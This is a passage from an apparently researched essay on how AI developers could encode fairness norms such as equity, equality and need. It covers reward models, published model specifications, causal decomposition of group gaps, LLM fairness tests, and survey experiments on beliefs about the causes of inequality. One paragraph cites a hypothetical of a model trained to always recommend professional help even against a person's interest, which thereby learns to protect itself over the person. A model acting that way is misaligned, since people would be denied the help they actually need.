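Yu and colleagues then used the reward model to train a language model to handle unsafe requests more gently. The training used one written principle, 2,000 prompts and no human comparisons. The trained model still refused most unsafe requests, but it offered an alternative more often.

None of this shows that a reward model can apply a norm of distribution. The 200 principles concern the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a text. A reader can check whether an answer avoids jargon just by reading it, but must also know who contributed what to check whether it divides things according to contribution.

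Principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better than vague ones, and this finding should still carry over to fairness. A rule such as "meet basic needs first, then divide the rest by contribution" determines a specific split, which "be fair to both groups" does not. If groups A and B share 100 units, each needs 20 to meet its basic needs, and A did 70 per cent of the work, then A gets 20 units plus 70 per cent of the remaining 60, which makes 62, and B gets 38.

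### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AI companies already publish documents that describe the values they want their models to have. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and uses it in training. It lists values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, including "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "protection of vulnerable groups". The first resembles equality, although it concerns how people are treated more than what share they receive, and the second overlaps somewhat with need. The list is in no particular order and has no item on reward for contribution.

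This is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, though they accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. They also want Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If someone asked whether a pay gap was fair, Claude would therefore probably describe several norms instead of giving a verdict based on one.

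In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care comes closest to fairness between groups. It means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A 2025 version of the Spec had a rule headed "Uphold fairness" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

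Neither Anthropic's list nor OpenAI's five values specifies which of equity, equality and need to apply. A developer who wanted a written norm to settle the 70/30 example would have to be more specific and choose examples carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example that recommends 50/50 when the gap came from luck would have this problem, but the norms would give different answers if the gap came from work.

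Even a well-written principle may have little effect, or the wrong effect, outside the situations used in training. Askell and colleagues think good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules tends to carry over better than rules imposed without explanation. Their example is a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. If they are right, a developer who trains a model to recommend proportional shares should also teach it why contribution matters.

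Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Neither statement is specifically about dividing resources. A developer could test a fairness norm by training a model on questions about wages and then asking it about hospital beds.

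### Checking causes against evidence

A written norm of equity still needs to know where a gap came from. Statisticians who study causal fairness divide a gap between two groups into three parts:

gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The direct effect on pay occurs when an employer pays members of one group less for the same work. The indirect effect occurs through something that group membership influences, such as occupation. The spurious part of the pay gap comes from a factor associated with both membership and pay, such as a region where wages are low and one group is more common.

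Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, illustrate the method with a hypothetical hospital that can operate on half of its cancer patients. Surgery helps more when the illness is more severe, and at any given severity it helps men and women equally. The clinicians therefore operate on everyone above a certain severity, which is close to Deutsch's norm of need. As a result, 75 per cent of the men but only 25 per cent of the women get surgery.

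The decomposition gives a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of −50 percentage points and a spurious effect of 0. Severity accounts for the whole gap, because the men are more severely ill on average. The women have regular screening tests, so doctors find their cancers earlier.

The factual question has been answered from the data, but the clinicians still have to decide whether the path through severity is fair. They might accept it because the women really are less ill, or they might think it unfair and allocate surgery as if the women had been diagnosed as late as the men. A regulator might also allow a limited gap, which Plecko and Bareinboim set at 20 points. The last column of the table follows from the equations in their example.

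| Decision about the path through severity | Men treated | Women treated | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Acceptable up to a gap of 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Unfair | 50% | 50% | 116 |

Closing the gap causes about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients, because some operations go to people who benefit less from them. Many people would reject that trade, but the decomposition doesn't show whether they should.

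Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect and hold that data cannot determine whether an effect is justified. One of their examples is the American lawsuit *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, about a company that required job applicants to have a high-school diploma. Applicants of some races were less likely to have one, and the court ruled that the company's business needs did not justify the requirement. If those needs had justified it, the legal judgment might have been different, even though the causal path from race through schooling to hiring would have been the same.

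In the 70/30 example, the fair division can depend heavily on which paths the norm accepts. Suppose that 10 units of the 40-unit gap are a direct effect of discrimination, 20 come through hours worked, and 10 come from region. A norm that accepts only the part due to hours leaves a gap of 20 units, so the fair division is 60/40. If B's members worked fewer hours because they had more children to look after, someone might reject that path too and arrive at 50/50. A written norm therefore has to specify which causes count, as well as whether to divide by contribution.

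### Whether language models can apply a norm

To apply the written norm, language models must be able to recognise a division that follows it and to find one themselves. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2024 with people. They used ten problems from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe, in which a decision-maker divides a few goods, and sometimes money, between people who value the goods differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

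People often chose divisions that gave every recipient the same satisfaction, which is a form of equality, but the models rarely did. In one problem, only one division made everyone equally satisfied, and 33 per cent of people proposed it. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. In another problem, the decision-maker could use five units of money to make the division equal. The equal division was found by 55 per cent of people, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and none from the other two models.

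The results changed when the models only had to choose from a menu of four or five options. GPT-4o then picked the equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem tested, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70 per cent of its answers overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 still chose it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The models' explanations help explain the difference. The models tended to allocate goods one at a time, giving each to whoever valued it most, and they sometimes compared numbers incorrectly. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the low figures for finding an equal division are probably out of date. Poor arithmetic explains the menu results less well, because the equal division was already on the list and two of the models consistently chose other options.

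Hosseini and Khanna also told the models to apply a particular kind of fairness, which is the simplest way to give a model a written norm. When told to minimise inequality, GPT-4o produced the intended division about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude improved on the other norms tested but still complied less than half the time.

A reward model scores answers that already exist, so its task is more like choosing a division from a menu than proposing one. The language model trained on those scores has to propose a division itself. A developer should therefore test the two separately, because the reward model could apply the norm correctly while the language model still failed to find the right answer.

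### Who chooses the norm

The most obvious objection is that a few employees of an AI company would decide what counts as fair for everyone who uses its models. A developer who writes down a norm has to answer Neuman's question of whose standard a model should follow. The candidates include the average person, experts and the people most at risk.

Developers who train on raters' choices make similar decisions less visibly when they decide whom to hire as raters, which prompts to show them and how to combine their choices. If most raters judge by equity and a minority by need, pooling their choices favours equity without anyone having argued for it. A published norm at least gives critics something to challenge. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that public clarity about how models behave matters for fairness as well as safety.

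Companies can also ask the public. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, helped choose rules for a chatbot by voting on existing rules or adding their own. In 2025 OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with a model's rankings based on the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and agreement was high on the principle of fairness.

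These exercises don't fully answer the objection. Voters can be as prejudiced as raters, although stereotypes probably affect answers about principles less than answers about two particular groups. People may also agree on fairness in general and still disagree about whether 70/30 or 40/60 is fair. OpenAI pointed out that people can interpret the same principle differently, which can lead to different rankings.

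A written norm can vary by setting. Deutsch's main hypothesis suggests equity for firms, equality for friendships and need for hospitals. He offered it mainly as a description of what people do, so a developer who adopted it would have to defend it as a recommendation. But it would probably override fewer people's judgments than a single norm for every setting.

### When the causes are in dispute

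Evidence about causes is often less clear than payroll records. Traag and Waltman point out that several causal diagrams will typically fit the same observations. One economist may treat occupation as a free choice that explains part of a pay gap, while another treats it as a result of discrimination, and both explanations may fit the same wage data.

Sometimes more data would not help. In the surgery example, clinicians operate on seven-eighths of the men who would live with surgery and die without it, but only half of the women in the same position, which seems unfair. But no hospital can observe the same patient both with and without surgery. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited observational and experimental data cannot show whether a policy treats these men and women equally. They propose that men and women with the same expected benefit should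 have the same chance of surgery, which clinicians can check. The policy that treats 75 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women meets this condition.

Defenders of a written norm can reply that training on raters' choices only replaces doubt about causes with the raters' guesses. With a written norm, the developer can state the doubt as a number. If the evidence gives a 30 per cent probability that the gap in the 70/30 example came from work, A's expected fair share under equity is 50 + 20 × 0.3, or 56 units. When better evidence appears, the developer can change the probability without changing the norm. A language model could also give a conditional answer, recommending 70/30 if the gap came from work and 50/50 if it came from luck.

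Someone still has to set the probability, and a developer who relies on one-sided sources could introduce the prejudice that the written norm was meant to keep out. Publishing the norm would not reveal this unless the developer also published the evidence about causes.

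## Whether judgments of group disparities follow beliefs about their causes

Developers who write down a norm of equity need to know what caused a gap between groups, while those who infer norms from raters' choices need to know what the raters think caused it. Both assume that people judge a gap partly by its cause. Opinions about causes and opinions about fairness do tend to correlate, but they would also correlate if people first decided whether a gap was fair and then chose a cause to match, or if they took both opinions from the same political party. In either case, stating the cause in a prompt might do little to change which answer a rater picks.

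### Ratings of a cancer-detection model

Few experiments ask people to judge how an AI system treats two groups while varying what they know about the reasons for a difference between the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, did this with a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". They told participants how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, and how much training data existed for each race. In one question, the separate models were 88 per cent accurate for A and 78 per cent for B, and A had three times as much data. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

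| Final system | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels up | 88% | 88% |
| Averages | 83% | 83% |
| Keeps the difference | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions combined seven versions of the accuracy figures with four versions of the data, which could be unstated, equal, or either three or twenty times larger for A.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the two equal systems as fairer than the unequal one. When the question gave no accuracy figures, they rated levelling up as fairest. But when one race's model was 10 points more accurate than the other's, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over averaging was statistically significant, but its lead over levelling up was less certain and was significant in only three of the four versions, even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1).

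The preference for keeping the difference is surprising, because levelling up makes cancer detection more accurate for one race and no less accurate for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point, much as Canadians judged a wage cut against the old wage. Some participants may also have rated levelling up lower because they doubted it was possible.

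The amount of data was the closest thing to a stated cause. Developers could probably improve a model that does worse on the race with less data by collecting more, but if it does worse on the race with more data, cancer may be harder to detect in those patients. When A had more data but lower accuracy, participants rated keeping the accuracy gap significantly higher than the alternatives in three of four comparisons. When A had more data and higher accuracy, keeping the gap still had the highest average rating, but the systems' ratings did not differ significantly.

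Tong and colleagues conclude that people find a gap less acceptable when they attribute it to unbalanced data, but their results support this only weakly. They report no test of whether the two patterns differ, and one result can be significant and another not even when the two are almost the same size. They also never asked participants why they thought the gap existed, so someone who thought B's cancers were harder to detect could have given the same ratings as someone who disliked any departure from the starting point.

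The researchers' use of independent t-tests adds to the doubt. These tests treat every rating as if it came from a different person, but the same people answered all the questions. Depending on the comparison, this can make a difference look more or less certain than it is.

The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited through graduate dormitories, a computer science department's mailing lists and data-science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 who answered too quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or gave nearly the same rating throughout. That left 85 people, of whom 79 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 4 or higher out of 7. Such people probably think of training data as a cause more readily than most raters would.

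Nina Grgić-Hlača and her co-workers asked about causes directly in a 2018 study of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They surveyed 576 people on whether such a tool could fairly use various facts about a defendant. Respondents also rated each fact on eight properties, including whether the defendant had any choice about it and whether it causes reoffending. The researchers could predict a person's verdict on fairness from that person's ratings more than 85 per cent of the time. This association is strong, but the same people supplied the ratings and the verdicts, so someone who already objected to the use of a fact could have rated its properties to fit.

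### The same gap with a different cause

Researchers can rule out that kind of rationalisation by randomly assigning people to read that a gap came from luck or from performance. If everything else is kept the same, any difference in judgment must come from what people read.

The largest experiment of this kind appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?*. The polling company Gallup collected the data in 2018 from about 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each person decided whether to redistribute money between two online workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. They could leave the earnings alone, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some people learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. A third group also read about a lottery,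 but half of any money they moved would be lost.

The NHH experiment's measure of inequality scores the three choices 1, 0.5 and 0. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Fairness Across the World*, a draft of the results, that people accepted 0.26 more inequality on average when it came from performance than from luck. The cost of moving money raised accepted inequality by only 0.05. These figures are good evidence that a stated cause changes people's judgments, at least about two strangers.

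The change varied greatly between countries. In the draft, it was largest in Canada and Australia and smallest in India and China. AlphaGalileo reports that most people in India and China opposed redistributing money gained by chance. A developer who adds the same sentence about luck to a prompt could therefore see a large effect among raters in Toronto and hardly any among raters in Shanghai.

This need not mean that Chinese raters ignore causes. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, pointed out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no concept of luck and see a meaning in everything that happens. Someone with this view could know that a lottery chose the winner and still believe that the winner was meant to have the money. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suggest that some Chinese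 respondents may instead be reluctant to make an active choice. If so, they may leave the split at $6 and nothing to avoid getting involved.

### How many people hold each view

Each person in the 60-country experiment made a single choice, so the researchers could not tell which fairness view any one of them held. They could still estimate how common each view was by comparing the randomly assigned groups. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe the method:

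- Egalitarians are the share who divide equally even after performance.
- Holders of the keep-holdings view are the share who accept inequality even after luck.
- Holders of the meritocratic view are the share who accept inequality after performance, minus the share who accept it after luck.

If 70 per cent of people accepted inequality due to performance and 40 per cent accepted inequality due to luck, the estimate would be 30 per cent egalitarian, 40 per cent keep-holdings and 30 per cent meritocratic. The meritocratic share is 70 minus 40, which is correct only if everyone who accepts inequality due to luck would also accept it due to performance.

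*A global geography of justice*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that about 50 per cent of people worldwide are meritocratic, 30 per cent egalitarian and just under 20 per cent keep-holdings. These shares do not fit the method. The same article gives the average inequality after luck as 0.366. No single choice can score above 1, so if that average is right, at least 36.6 per cent of people must have accepted some inequality after luck, and the keep-holdings share should be at least that high.

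That would be more than twice the 15 per cent estimated for the Norwegian business students, although the method defines the keep-holdings view loosely. It counts someone who moves $1.50 to the unlucky worker as holding that view, even though that person has changed the holdings. *Value in equality* (2025), an IPSP policy brief on inequality, estimates that 35.2 per cent want no redistribution, another 38.7 per cent want to redistribute opportunities, and 25.6 per cent want to redistribute final outcomes.

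*Fairness Across the World*, a working paper by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), reports in its abstract that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world and that both other views have substantial support in many countries. The abstract gives no worldwide shares. Countries disagree largely over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Even so, the cause of inequality affected judgments in the pooled sample far more than the cost of redistribution did.

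### Guessing at effort

Outside experiments, people seldom learn exactly why someone fell behind, and they may use the person's group as a clue. Cappelen, Falch and Tungodden (2025), in *Why society offers less sympathy when men fall behind*, summarise studies with more than 35,000 Americans. In the main experiment, a representative sample considered a man and a woman who had done the same online job, for which the more productive worker had earned $6 and the other nothing. The share of participants who gave the low earner nothing was 31.1 per cent when that worker was a woman and 38.4 per cent when it was a man. This difference is about as large as the one between Republicans and everyone else.

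In a separate sample, 53 per cent of people thought the low performer had tried less hard than the higher earner when the low performer was a man, and 44 per cent thought so when it was a woman. The researchers call the mechanism statistical fairness discrimination, which means treating people differently because their group seems to be evidence of how deserving they are, rather than out of dislike.

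An earlier version of the research, Cappelen, Falch and Tungodden (2019), in *The Boy Crisis*, explains the idea with a model in which a worker's productivity has three parts:

productivity = effort + advantage of the worker's sex + chance

Suppose a spectator believes that men have a slight advantage at the task and that half of all workers try hard. Suppose also that trying hard always beats not trying, and that a man always beats a woman who makes the same effort. If a man loses to a woman, the spectator can be sure that she tried hard and he did not. If a woman loses to a man, three equally likely combinations of effort could explain it: both tried hard, neither did, or only he did. In the first two, she tried as hard as he did.

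A spectator who wants to reward effort will therefore give more to a losing woman than to a losing man. The spectator applies the same norm to both and may have no hostility toward men. The difference in treatment comes entirely from the belief that men have an advantage, and that belief may be false.

The 2019 experiment tested this explanation. If people simply cared less about men, they should also have given less to men who lost by luck, but they gave these men the same amount as women who lost by luck. They also treated pairs of men and pairs of women alike. Each luck condition had only about 250 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest bias against men.

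Beliefs about effort explain only part of the difference in the larger study. Accounting for them reduced the gap in refusals to help by about half. A simple calculation suggests why they could hardly have explained all of it. The low performer's sex changed the share of people who blamed effort by 9 percentage points and the share who gave nothing by 7.3 points. To explain the whole gap, people who blamed effort would have to be about 80 points more likely to give nothing than people who did not. To explain half, they would have to be about 40 points more likely, which is still a large difference.

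The researchers also asked more than 13,000 Americans about men and women as groups. Of these, 54.2 per cent supported government help for women who fall behind in education and work, and 42.2 per cent supported it for men. Lack of effort was the cause of men's disadvantage according to 46.7 per cent, while 32.5 per cent said the same of women's. This comparison is closer to one a rater might make than the choice between two workers. But researchers cannot randomly assign the true cause of men's difficulties, so the survey can only show that the beliefs and the policy views differ in the same direction.

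People can also misjudge a cause that the researchers have described accurately. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) paired online workers to compete for a single prize and asked 1,170 American spectators how to divide it. In some contests, the researchers chose the winner either by performance or by a coin toss, and told spectators how likely it was that the toss had decided the winner. In others, they multiplied each worker's output by a random number, which gave one worker an unfair advantage. Spectators saw the multipliers but not the workers' performances.

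The spectators needed to work out how likely it was that the better performer had lost. With coin tosses this is easy, because the toss picks the wrong winner half the time. With multipliers, the formula for a winner who had the advantage is

chance that the better performer lost = 1 − 0.5 / F(m)

where m is the winner's multiplier divided by the loser's, and F(m) is the chance that the loser's raw output was less than m times the winner's. Most workers perform at similar levels, so a small advantage decides many contests. The following figures assume that, in about two-thirds of pairs, the two outputs differ by roughly 20 per cent or less.

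| Winner's advantage | Chance that the better performer lost |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 40% | 48% |

The first 10 per cent of advantage lowers the chance that the better performer wins by more than the next 30 per cent does. But the spectators increased redistribution roughly in line with the size of the advantage, so they were too lenient towards winners with a small advantage. On average, they moved 27.6 per cent of the prize to the loser when luck came from coin tosses and 23.3 per cent when it came from multipliers. Telling them how likely it was that the better performer had won significantly reduced this difference.

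A prompt that mentions group A's better schools has the same weakness as the multipliers. It states a cause but leaves raters to work out how much the schools mattered. If they underestimate small advantages, they will too often credit A's 70 units to work and choose 70/30, even though they believe they have accounted for the schools.

### Racial gaps in the United States

People already have opinions about what causes disparities between real, politically important groups. Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, surveyed 11,403 American adults between 2019 and 2023, about half of them Black and half white. They also surveyed 2,005 teenagers.

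People disagreed less about the size of the gaps than about the reasons for them. Most adults (81 per cent) knew that white people earn more than Black people on average, though many misjudged how the gap has changed and how easily children escape poverty. Respondents thought that 44 per cent of Black children from the poorest fifth of families rise to at least the middle fifth, when the true figure is 25 per cent. White Republicans tended to attribute racial gaps to individual decisions and lack of effort, while Black respondents and white Democrats were much more likely to point to slavery, discrimination and racism.

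Of all the beliefs in the survey, those about the causes of group disparities best predicted whether someone supported policies such as preferential college admissions, reparations and higher spending on poor families. Support for these policies also correlated with behaviour that had real consequences, such as signing petitions to Congress or donating part of a possible $1,000 lottery prize.

The correlation probably exaggerates the influence of beliefs because of how the survey measured them. One question asked whether Black people could be as well off as white people "if Black people would only try harder", a statement political scientists use to measure racial resentment. A person might agree with it as much out of hostility as from a considered view of the labour market, and that hostility could separately lead them to oppose the policies.

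Alesina and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, randomly assigning respondents to watch one of three videos or none. One video showed the earnings gap since the 1970s, another compared the chances of Black and white children, and the third explained the origins and consequences of systemic racism. The first two changed respondents' beliefs about the size of the gaps but not their views on policy. The video on systemic racism increased support for both race-targeted policies and general redistribution.

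The contrast between the videos makes it unlikely that just any reminder of racial inequality would have had the same effect, and it suggests that explaining a gap affects judgments more than reporting its size. But a video about systemic racism can also arouse sympathy or lead viewers to guess which answer the researchers want, so its effect may not come from a changed belief about causes.

Evidence on hiring points the other way. Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth gave Americans information about the extent of discrimination against Black job applicants. Their beliefs about discrimination moved closer together, but their support for pro-Black policies did not converge to a similar degree. Alesina and colleagues, describing the same result, report that the information did not narrow even the differences in perception between the parties. On both accounts, people still disagreed about policy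 after learning about one cause of the gap.

Someone can judge a gap between groups unfair without supporting a particular way to close it. For example, discrimination in hiring is one cause among many, and a person can consider it unjust but still oppose preferential hiring as a remedy. A preference pair often mixes the two judgments, because one answer both explains a gap and recommends a remedy. A rater who accepts the explanation may reject the answer because of the recommendation.

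Some people also oppose redistribution because of who would benefit. IPSP concludes that racial antagonism matters where rich ethnic majorities restrict redistribution to keep it from benefiting poor minorities. A statement about the cause of the gap would make little difference to a rater with this motive. The same brief reports an experiment in which the effort of the poor influenced redistribution most, for both rich and poor participants, so antagonism seems to add to beliefs about effort rather than replace them.

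### Explanations chosen to fit values

People sometimes judge first and then choose a cause that fits the judgment. American conservatives usually explain social problems by personal failings, and liberals by circumstances. In 2010 the psychologists Scott Morgan, Elizabeth Mullen and Linda Skitka showed that this pattern can reverse. When people explained the behaviour of Marines accused of killing Iraqi civilians, or of police officers accused of wrongly killing a cougar loose in Chicago, conservatives put more weight on the situation than liberals did. If conservatives held a general theory that people are responsible for what they do, they should have applied it to the Marines too. They seem instead to have preferred whichever explanation suited their values.

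Self-interest can have a similar influence. Almås and colleagues find the international evidence consistent with a self-serving bias, in which people adopt the beliefs about inequality that favour them. In the American experiment where economic rewards changed beliefs about effort and luck, successful people also preferred not to learn the true reasons for their success (*Misperceiving economic success*). This is hard to explain if they only wanted to judge inequality accurately.

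Parents' politics may be a third influence. In the survey on racial gaps, teenagers aged 13 to 17 already disagreed about causes along the same lines as adults, in keeping with their parents' politics, and were more divided than adults on some questions. They may have learned the explanation and the policy together rather than deriving one from the other. Adults' views were also slow to change. White respondents became somewhat more aware of racial disparities just after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, but among Republicans the change soon faded.

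Still, beliefs about causes are not only excuses, because they also change with economic conditions that nobody chose. In *The paradox of inequality that isn't*, Ehmes and Gangl analysed three decades of surveys from 39 rich democracies and found that belief in success through merit falls moderately as inequality rises. An influential earlier finding was that inequality strengthens this belief, as one would expect if people used it to reconcile themselves to their society.

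In the 60-country experiment, respondents divided money between two workers and also rated possible reasons why the rich in their country are richer than the poor. If they had mostly chosen reasons to justify their fairness views, those who left more inequality between the workers should also have been more inclined to attribute wealth to hard work. In the draft results, Almås and colleagues report that fairness preferences and beliefs were uncorrelated, while each was associated with support for redistribution. A single decision about two workers is a crude measure of someone's fairness view, but a sample this large should have revealed even a fairly weak correlation.

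### From correlation to cause

Studies have repeatedly found that people who attribute inequality to merit support less redistribution. The economist Soeren Harrs notes surprisingly little evidence on whether conflicts over welfare come from different beliefs or from different fairness preferences. Comparing raters' stated beliefs with their choices would not settle this question, since either could influence the other.

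One way to isolate the effect of a belief is to find something random that changes it. *Misperceiving economic success* used economic rewards for this purpose, in what statisticians call a two-stage analysis. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect of belief = effect of reward on accepted inequality / effect of reward on belief

Suppose that a reward strengthens belief in effort by 10 points and raises accepted inequality by 3 points. Each point of belief then seems to add 0.3 points of accepted inequality. This estimate is correct only if the reward affects accepted inequality solely through the belief. If winning also makes people more comfortable with inequality, whatever they believe about effort, and this accounts for 2 of the 3 points, the true effect is 0.1 points per point of belief.

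Stating a cause in a prompt raises the same problem. Telling raters that group B worked fewer hours may change what they believe, but it may also hint at which answer the developer expects. Random assignment would show how the statement affects their choices. To attribute that effect to belief, the developer would need evidence that raters accepted the statement and that it did not influence them in some other way.

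The evidence that beliefs about causes change people's judgments is strongest when people judge unfamiliar individuals and trust what researchers tell them about the cause. With real groups, beliefs about effort explain perhaps half of the difference in how people treat men and women who fall behind, and the effect of the video on systemic racism suggests that explanations can change views on policy. But party, self-interest and feelings about the group also shape which explanations people accept. Adding a sentence about the cause to a prompt should therefore change raters' choices more when the prompt concerns "group A" and "group B" than when it concerns Black and white Americans, because fewer raters will have already decided on the cause.

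## Whether a rater's norm can be inferred from stated causes

If a sentence about the cause of a gap changes which answer a rater picks, the change is evidence about the rater's norm, because the sentence should matter to someone who goes by equity but not to someone who goes by equality. Whether such responses are enough to recover the norm is a question of identifiability. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model of how people choose identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices would be enough to recover the values behind them. If two norms lead to the same choice in every prompt, adding more raters won't show which norm they follow.

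### Four norms and two causes

The table adds the keep-holdings view to the 70/30 example. It lists how many of the 100 units a rater would ideally give A if the rater believes the stated cause.

| Norm | Gap came from work | Gap came from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 70 | 50 |
| Equality | 50 | 50 |
| Need | 40 | 40 |
| Keep-holdings | 70 | 70 |

Equity gives the same number as the keep-holdings view when the stated cause is work, and the same number as equality when it is luck. A developer who states only one of these causes therefore can't distinguish equity from one of the other views. No two rows of the table are the same, so a rater who divides the units once under each cause reveals their norm.

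A single prompt with a mixed cause cannot establish that a rater follows equity. If the prompt attributes half the gap to work and half to luck, an equity rater would ideally give A 60 units, which matches none of the other norms. But a rater who always splits the difference between equal shares and existing holdings would also choose 60, whatever the cause. Only a second prompt with a different cause would show that this rater ignores causes.

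Preference pairs require more questions because each offers only two divisions. If raters always pick the division closer to their ideal, three comparisons separate the four norms: 70/30 against 50/50 when the cause is work, the same pair when the cause is luck, and 50/50 against 40/60 with either cause. An equity rater picks 70/30 after work and 50/50 after luck, while a keep-holdings rater picks 70/30 both times. An egalitarian picks 50/50 in all three comparisons. A rater who goes by need picks 50/50 in the first two and 40/60 in the third.

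Two comparisons are enough if the developer can choose the second after seeing the answer to the first. If a rater prefers 70/30 to 50/50 when the stated cause is work, the rater either follows equity or lets people keep what they have, and repeating the comparison with luck as the cause shows which. If the rater prefers 50/50, the norm is equality or need, and a choice between 50/50 and 40/60 shows which. Raters also make mistakes. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a rater answers all three comparisons correctly only 73 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92 per cent.

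Inferring a rater's norm this way depends on the prompt stating a cause. If it doesn't, an equity rater's ideal for A is 50 + 20p units, where p is the probability the rater assigns to the gap having come from work. An equity rater who is sure it came from luck chooses as an egalitarian would, and one who is sure it came from work chooses like someone with the keep-holdings view. If 60 of 100 raters choose 70/30 over 50/50 when the prompt gives no cause, at least three explanations fit, and they lead to different predictions about what those raters would choose if a cause were stated.

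| Explanation | Choose 70/30 after work | Choose 70/30 after luck |
|---|---|---|
| All go by equity, and 60 assume work | 100 | 0 |
| 60 go by equity and assume work, 40 go by equality | 60 | 0 |
| 60 keep holdings, 40 go by equality | 60 | 60 |

### Needs that people bring on themselves

A rater who goes by need may discount a need that the group brought on itself. As before, a rater who disregards 20 of B's 60 units of need for this reason favours 50/50 instead of 40/60. This rater is responding to the cause of the need, which a design that varies only the cause of the holdings can't reveal.

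| Norm | Work, need from misfortune | Work, need from own choices | Luck, need from misfortune | Luck, need from own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Equality | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Need | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need, minus self-caused need | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Keep-holdings | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If every prompt described B's extra need as self-inflicted, a developer would record these discounting raters as egalitarians. If no prompt explained the need, the raters would have to guess. A discounting rater who thinks B's extra need is self-caused with probability q would ideally give A

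40(1 − q) + 50q = 40 + 10q

units, under the same squared loss that gives 50 + 20p for equity.

One sentence can also affect both beliefs. "B worked fewer hours" explains why B holds less, but a rater may also take it as the reason B is in need. A discounting rater who reads it that way gives A 50 units after work and 40 after luck. Like an equity rater, this rater gives A more when the gap came from work. Giving different shares for different causes therefore does not prove that a rater follows equity, and the developer also has to look at the size of the shares.

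The needs should vary independently of the causes. Suppose that in every prompt about work the groups' needs are 70 and 30, and in every prompt about luck they are 50 and 50. Dividing by need then gives A 70 units after work and 50 after luck, as equity does. A similar correlation could easily arise in realistic prompts, because people who work longer hours may also need more for travel and childcare.

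If the needs stay fixed at 40 and 60, a rater who favours whichever group holds less might choose 40/60 every time, just as a rater who goes by need would. If the prompt reverses the needs, so that A needs 60 and B needs 40, only the rater who goes by need switches to 60/40.

### How 271 business students responded to causes

Economists already classify people by how they respond to the causes of inequality. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) define each fairness view as a rule for how much a spectator moves from a winner to a loser, given z, the probability that chance decided who won. The definitions below are for a winner who has $6 and a loser who has nothing.

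- An egalitarian moves $3 whatever z is.
- A libertarian, meaning someone with the keep-holdings view, moves nothing whatever z is.
- A meritocrat moves more as z rises, and moves $3 when z is 1.

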